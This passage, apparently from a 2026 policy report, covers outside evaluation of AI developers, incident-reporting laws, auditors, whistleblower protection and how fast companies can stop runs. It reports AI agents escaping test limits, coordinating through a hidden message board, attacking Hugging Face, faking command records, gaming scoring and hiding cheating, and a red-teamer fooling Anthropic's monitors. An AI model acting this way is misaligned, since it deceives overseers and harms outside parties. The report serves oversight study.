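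Evaluators who use a questionnaire also learn only about what they think to ask. Cotra (2026) explained in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR could ask about specific worries but could not make requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see everything the companies had supplied. When more people could discuss the material, they raised points the group had missed. The report covered February and March, so it could not have revealed the message board that agents at OpenAI started in May.

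For three weeks, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. A written description of the monitors would probably not have exposed these weaknesses. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR and Redwood Research repeated the exercise at OpenAI and again found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

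The Hugging Face investigators originally had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they received a much fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, in mid-August. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes the Redwood investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others, so a report written after the first two days might have missed the main organiser.

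OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board from May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could read what the main model had done, but they had no access to the model itself, so they could not run it again under other conditions to find out what had caused its behaviour. Jackson and Ford objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. But OpenAI redacted relatively little. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report, and METR stated that any other important omission was noted in the text.

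At Anthropic, METR had broad access but could publish little of what it learned. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the index scores, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR that the answer was about two. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, and other experts might have interpreted it differently.

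METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### AI as a reader of evidence about AI

To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have to finish 72 a day, in less than seven minutes apiece, and these transcripts were extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". According to Jackson and Ford, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

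An AI reader's errors distort some findings much more than others. Suppose it catches 90% of the transcripts that contain a certain behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 60% of agents took part in an attack, it would report a similar figure, 56%. But if only 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contain some rare behaviour, it would flag about 12 of them along with 64 that don't contain it. People could check those 76 by hand, but they would not see the one it missed. Findings about what most agents did are therefore more reliable than a finding that something never happened.

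METR's investigators made some allowance for such errors. Their classifier could not reliably tell attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. They also sampled runs at random, and in 9 of 30 (30%) the agent had received work that traced back to the main organiser. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 49%, which shows that the organiser's influence was widespread but leaves its extent uncertain.

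A model might also be too lenient towards copies of itself. Investigators could give the same transcripts to another company's model and compare the answers, but a developer may be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

The records may also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look as though they had run a different command. These changes were small, but they would mislead a human reader as easily as an AI. In October, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure.

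### METR's October proposal

METR drew on these engagements to develop a standard way of working with developers, which it published in October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the questions on which the public needs more evidence, in three guides. The alignment guide covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. The control guide covers whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third covers how much automation is speeding up capability growth. The answers affect one another, because poorly aligned agents are more dangerous if they can avoid detection, and a reassuring answer goes out of date sooner if capabilities are growing faster.

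METR concluded from the Frontier Risk Report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was more promising than assessing each model at its public release. Regular assessments can cover models that a company uses internally for months or never releases.

Under the proposal's redaction rule, which also applied at Anthropic, METR may always disclose that a developer has removed something and whether it mattered to the findings. That rule went further than METR's practice in the spring. Anthropic's February risk report had relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

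The rule stops a heavily redacted report from passing as a complete one. Readers learned that little of importance was missing in OpenAI's case, but that most of the best evidence was missing in Anthropic's. They still can't tell whether the missing material would strengthen or weaken the conclusion. The rule also doesn't cover evidence the evaluator never received, so a company could refuse a request and have nothing to redact. An evaluator could close this gap by publishing a list of refused requests, much as METR disclosed the check that Anthropic dropped.

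OpenAI restricts how Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, can use what employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to attest. If the same terms had applied at Anthropic, METR would have needed the company's approval to report that one researcher thought hiring was the main cause of the speed-up.

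### Evidence before verification

Some of the demand for outside evaluators comes from proposals to slow AI development, which would require verifying that companies kept their promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that this focus on verification is premature. To verify a claim, an evaluator needs the claim to be precise enough to be proved false and needs an accepted way to test it. In her view, companies' safety claims are too general for that, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. She therefore argued that evaluators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

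Her first reason is that companies need to know in detail what their competitors do about safety before they can agree on standards. Legal and social obstacles make private exchanges difficult, so companies learn mainly from what others publish. Her second reason is that publication lets scientists outside the industry take part. These scientists could be harmed by a loss of control but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

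The third reason is that readers can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was careful or too friendly to the company. This also partly answers Gyges, because an evaluator's personal ties matter less when readers can check its evidence instead of relying on its judgement, as they largely had to with the Anthropic assessment. Cotra concedes that complete openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report, for example, included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

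Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead starts with developers' safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. One claim that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions, during internal use. A single clear case would refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder. If an evaluator examines 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), or 10,000 cases in a million sessions. Testing such a claim produces useful evidence even when it cannot settle whether the claim is true, so the two approaches are more similar in practice than they sound.

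### The objection that publication helps competitors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions on similar grounds. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

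The objection is strongest for the evidence METR gathered at Anthropic. An account of which bottlenecks a company has overcome, and how, is close to instructions for its competitors. If faster progress is the danger, publishing that account could add to it. Cotra's first reason even supports the objection here, since competitors would learn about faster research through the same public channel she wants them to use to learn about safety.

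The objection is much weaker for other kinds of evidence. Knowing how many incidents a company had, or how often its monitors missed a planted attack, does little to speed up a competitor and may help it make its own models safer. The Hugging Face report contained a lot of this kind of evidence. Some measures of progress may also be less sensitive than companies suggest. For example, OpenAI released data in November on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time.

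A company would often make the same redactions whether it wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading or to protect its commercial lead, so outsiders cannot infer its motive from them. Publishing the evidence after a delay would help with part of the problem. A year-old analysis of bottlenecks would be less useful to competitors. It would come too late to serve as a warning, but readers could check whether METR had judged the evidence well and decide how far to trust its next verdict.

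### Governments and industry totals

Companies could also give sensitive evidence to governments in confidence. In its 2025 *AI action plan comment* to the US government, METR recommended that officials measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has also proposed tiers of disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that disclosure duties might discourage developers from looking for risks.

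Confidential reporting keeps secrets from competitors and informs officials who may have the power to act. But it does not provide most of the benefits Cotra wants from publication. Other companies learn nothing about safety practice, independent scientists cannot contribute, and the public has to trust the officials' judgement as well as the evaluator's. The officials also need enough expertise to interpret evidence that researchers at METR and Anthropic disagreed about.

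Industry-wide figures can be public without exposing any one company, but an average may hide the company that matters. Suppose four developers have acceleration factors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9. The average is 1.3, which sounds mild even though one company has nearly doubled its pace. That company could also work out that its competitors average 1.1, so it would learn more from the figure than the public would. Publishing the highest factor without a name would give a better warning, though with so few frontier developers, people might guess whose it was.

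### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project went much further in *Plan A*, its July 2026 recommendation for how the United States should handle the arrival of superintelligence. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and practise "total research transparency". As Cotra describes it, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that one researcher can run. The trained models would stay secure, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

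Evaluators would then no longer have to justify each question in advance. They could follow up anything odd and discuss it with anyone from the first day. Checking compliance would be simpler too. Regulators could write a rule in general terms, because researchers at competing companies would notice if someone violated its intent, and they have the expertise and incentive to say so. A company would also find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to it.

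The plan answers the objection about competitors by making openness part of a joint agreement. If one company published all its research today, others would use it to go faster. Under the agreement, the parties could see a dangerous method and ban it for everyone. The safety of this openness depends on the agreement holding, because a country that withdrew would keep the others' research. Cotra calls the idea a very tall order, since companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on third-party auditing. Even with total transparency, people would still have to read everything disclosed, though many more of them could share the work.

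### Estimates from public sources

Outsiders can test some released models without the developers' involvement, as METR has done with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. To judge the pace of research inside a company, however, they have to rely on indirect signs, each of which can mislead.

Professional profiles, job advertisements and financial filings give a rough idea of how many people a company employs, but not how many do research. Suppose a company grows from 2,000 staff to 4,000 while its researchers increase only from 800 to 1,000. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, an outsider using total staff would calculate that hiring made research 1.41 times as fast (√2), when the correct figure is 1.12 (√1.25).

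Computing power is also hard to estimate. Analysts can estimate a company's total supply from its data centres and then guess how much went into one model. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the estimate for each model is uncertain by a factor of four. A true fourfold increase from one model to the next could look like anything from no growth to 16-fold growth. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration because it had the internal figures.

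Revenue is easier to measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises. For example, if one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts at $1 billion and grows 10-fold, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

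The most useful public data is often what companies volunteer, such as Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Kwa, a METR researcher, used that figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's staff were working. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and public data is not enough to show who is right.

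## Who can make a developer answer: reporting laws, auditors and employees

METR could question Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it to. Regulators, prosecutors and courts don't need an invitation, and unlike METR they can impose penalties. But they need a reason to act, such as a reportable incident or evidence of a broken law, and they need someone to tell them about it, which in 2026 was usually the developer.

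### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The idea behind it, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the law mainly requires a large developer to publish a framework with its thresholds for catastrophic risk, to publish any change to it within 30 days, and not to lie about the risks or its compliance.

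The developer must also follow its framework, so an otherwise voluntary promise, such as a warning threshold, becomes legally binding if the company includes it there. The company can later remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

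Developers must also report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
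- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text of the law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. Some summaries make the law sound broader than it is. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), for example, describes an incident as behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control, but under the statute, loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt.

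According to Brookings, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the report need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain it under the state's public records law.

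SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summaries cover only the company's own assessments, so they will not include a problem the company has not recognised.

The state had done little visible enforcement by the autumn. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with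 latest model releases*). The duty to follow one's own framework makes this kind of case possible. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing basic questions, such as which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

Few people have the expertise to do that work, and many of them move between government and the companies. After contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group joined California's emergency office, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

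### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was not in force during the events of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the Act, developers must report an incident within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version lowered the fines and left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. When Hochul announced the deal in December 2025, her office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

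The Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make its own rules. This may turn out to be its main advantage over California's law, because an office that works only on frontier AI can build expertise and adjust the details without waiting for the legislature. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

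The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

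The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

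However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's reporting rules, and so these powers, may not cover the model that did most of the damage. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one, an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which gives the AI Office a better argument, but only about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it.

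### What the laws would have required in May and June

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told the August hearing that the attack as a whole "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The text supports this reading. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. In July, agents falsified records of their commands and tried to hide their cheating from OpenAI. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deceit towards the developer, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company, but OpenAI would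 have judged that first.

The earlier warnings fit the definition even less well. In May and June, staff saw agents sharing notes and going where they weren't allowed. This behaviour broke the rules of the test but did not obviously deceive anyone. The developer would not have had to report either observation in California, and probably not in Europe, where a serious incident requires actual harm.

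A broader definition would have helped only if the deadline had also been short. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The table shows when reports would have been due if each rule had covered the two warnings.

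| Rule | Time allowed | Sighting around 26 May | Alert of 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 29 May | 30 June |
| EU code, for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 31 May | 2 July |
| Federal bill | 7 days | 2 June | 4 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 10 June | 12 July |

Agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI could have reported the June alert a day after the break-in began and still met the deadline. A report about the May sighting would have arrived a month before the attack, but the law doesn't allow the state's emergency office to stop a test. The office could have alerted others and asked OpenAI questions, which might have led someone there to connect the May sighting with the June alert.

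Deadlines that run from discovery also do nothing about slow discovery. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. In such a case, a company could report an incident more than two months after it happened and still meet a 15-day deadline.

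State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was defending his own record while running for Congress, but he was not alone in wanting a stricter law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

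### Voluntary reporting in Washington

The United States has no general federal law on AI, and no federal law requires developers to report incidents like these. Congress can still question developers in public. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by the TechSpot writer midian182, reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a separate letter with a deadline of 24 September. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" and said Altman had declined an invitation to appear. Witnesses can decline an invitation, but Congress can compel them to appear with a subpoena.

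METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify to the Senate. He told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He mainly asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He also said that about 10,000 agents were launched in OpenAI's evaluation (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). On that count, about 7% of them joined the attack.

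METR had already made more detailed proposals. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wanted those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which METR could do at OpenAI. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

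With more disclosure, Congress and the public would learn what had happened, but somebody would still have to act on it. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that would examine these incidents much as investigators examine plane crashes, with the power to compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

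In October, the White House moved towards incident reporting without a new law. Its AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The three federal agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

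This definition fits the May sighting much better than SB 53 does, since agents were already using the internet without permission. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident, which would cover many less serious cases. They advise companies to find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood the wider problem, but the guidance did not exist then, and companies are not legally required to follow it now.

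AI companies' promise to hire outside auditors is also voluntary. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

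The auditors will therefore start before those standards exist. How much they can contribute depends on terms such as what they may see, what they may publish and whom they may alert, which METR's engagements have shown to be important. They also have a conflict of interest, because the company they examine hires them and can choose someone else next year. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does the job badly. The Accord's auditors could still be much better than none, particularly at companies that have rarely invited evaluators in.

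### Employees as early witnesses

For seven weeks before the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI employees could have warned anyone outside the company. Employees also know what is normal for a system, which an investigator needs weeks to learn, and they can see evidence before lawyers decide whether to release it.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the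 person anyway.

However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintained the internal software service and found it full of notes that agents had left for one another might not. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, but the agents' behaviour in May may not have violated any law.

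The protection also depends on whom an employee tells. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or external evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR cannot rely on the protection.

This gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.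 He said talking to METR was his job.

The two accounts may not fully contradict each other. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge what happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Both sides have an incentive to describe the case in a particular way, OpenAI as a matter of confidentiality and the researchers as a matter of safety.

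The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever account is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the case had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less, which matters because METR relies partly on interviews with employees. A written rule on what staff may tell an approved evaluator would protect both them and the company. For example, it could allow staff to discuss any safety incident while keeping training methods confidential.

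Some employees leave so they can speak publicly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. Mission Local reports that an Anthropic researcher quit publicly over safety in the autumn. Others join an evaluator, as researchers from Anthropic and Google did when they moved to METR in September. They bring an understanding of how a company works that questionnaires rarely capture. But former employees lose access to new evidence on the day they leave, so their knowledge of the newest models goes out of date within months, and they usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements.

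### Attorneys general and courts

State attorneys general could act on the Hugging Face attack without relying on an AI law. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of 24 August, about five weeks after the company disclosed its role. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and a court can punish a company that ignores it. Other states asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation.

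A request to preserve documents matters because evidence about AI agents is easy to lose. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, it accidentally erased the first message board. Prosecutors can also ask for what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, whereas METR had agreed not to investigate how staff responded.

Private groups can sue as well. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. The group accuses the company of violating the state's computer-access law and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

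Existing laws fit such cases poorly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to show when nobody told an agent to attack. Claims for negligence or a defective product may succeed, but Ohm expected confusing case law. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning the company would pay even if it had been careful. That proposal might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley's version, "if you break it, you pay for it", was broader.

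Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of it can change what a company does beforehand. A company that bears only a small part of the harm from a missed warning has a reason to wait too long before acting, and making it pay for all the harm would remove that reason. This works only for damage the company can afford to pay for, so liability is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

The prospect of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to write less down. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which records what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Legislators could weaken this incentive by barring plaintiffs from using a report as evidence if it was filed promptly, while still letting them obtain the underlying records. Companies would then risk less by reporting early, and victims could still sue.

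### Who could act within weeks

The break-in came only 14 days after the alert of 27 June. The table compares that interval with how soon each body could act, based on legal deadlines and what happened in 2026.

| Who | How soon | Strongest available action |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Minutes to days | Stop the test, if they have the authority; otherwise raise the alarm |
| EU AI Office | A report within 2 to 15 days, if the rules cover the model | Order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
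| California's emergency office | A report within 15 days of discovery, if the incident qualifies | Pass the report to other authorities |
| State attorneys general | Subpoena about 5 weeks after disclosure | Compel evidence and sue for penalties |
| Private plaintiffs | Lawsuit 10 weeks after disclosure | Obtain an injunction or damages |
| Senate subcommittee | Hearing 10 weeks after disclosure | Compel testimony |

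The times for prosecutors, plaintiffs and senators start from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. All three could have acted sooner if they had known earlier. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but somebody has to bring evidence to court, and in June OpenAI held that evidence. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office, so Hugging Face could have reported this one on 16 July, though it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

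Of the new arrangements, the auditors that companies have promised to hire by 31 December could come closest to acting in time. An auditor who visits once a year would have missed both warnings, but an auditor could have intervened between 5 and 7 July if they had received every serious security alert as it was raised and had to tell a regulator when a company restarted a test without explaining the cause. The standards due in January could require this arrangement of the six companies, but a company that later withdrew from the Accord would face no legal penalty.

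## How quickly developers and governments can respond

Carrying out a decision to act on a warning can take from a fraction of a second to several years. Software can block an agent's next command immediately, while a joint slowdown requires competitors to agree on terms and check that the others keep to them. The fastest responses usually require the fewest resources and are the easiest to reverse, but they deal with a single run or model and leave the wider trend unchanged.

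The table shows five responses from 2026, with each lag measured from the earliest published sign of the problem. The people in charge did not always know about that sign at the time.

| Response | Earliest sign | Action | Lag | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Internal use begins, 24 February | 7 April | 6 weeks | Similar model on general release 9 weeks later |
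| US government restricts access to two Anthropic models | Not public | 12 June | Unknown | 18 days |
| OpenAI pauses research in which models run code | Message board seen, about 26 May | Late July | About 8 weeks | Some work resumed quickly; some still paused on 18 August |
| Anthropic pauses hacking tests and higher-risk training | Unauthorised access, April | Late July or August | 3 months or more | Up to several weeks; some training still paused on 31 August |
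| OpenAI restricts work on its unreleased model Astra | Test results, early August | 7 August | Days | Much of the work still paused on 18 August |

OpenAI restricted Astra within days because the company was testing for a capability it had defined in advance, and its rules already called for a response. In the two slowest cases, either nobody had noticed the behaviour or one team had seen it and the others had not heard about it. Most of the delay came before anyone decided to act.

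### Stopping a run

A company stops a run when a monitor or an employee reports that agents are doing something dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted after the Hugging Face attack. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the agent's actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, which addresses the earlier problem that no single group was responsible. The teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

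Under these rules, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. A response in that time would have been fast enough to protect OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, but it might be too slow for faster agents. Anthropic says its new software for hacking tests blocks an escape attempt before the command runs and ends the task without waiting for a person, then alerts someone.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. Monitors can also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, a test with 10,000 agents would produce about ten false alarms, and staff who had just dismissed nine of them might dismiss a real one. In a similar case at Anthropic, human reviewers rejected some correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

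### Restricting a model

A developer can withhold a finished model from the public if its misuse could do too much harm. On 7 April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had models with the same abilities.

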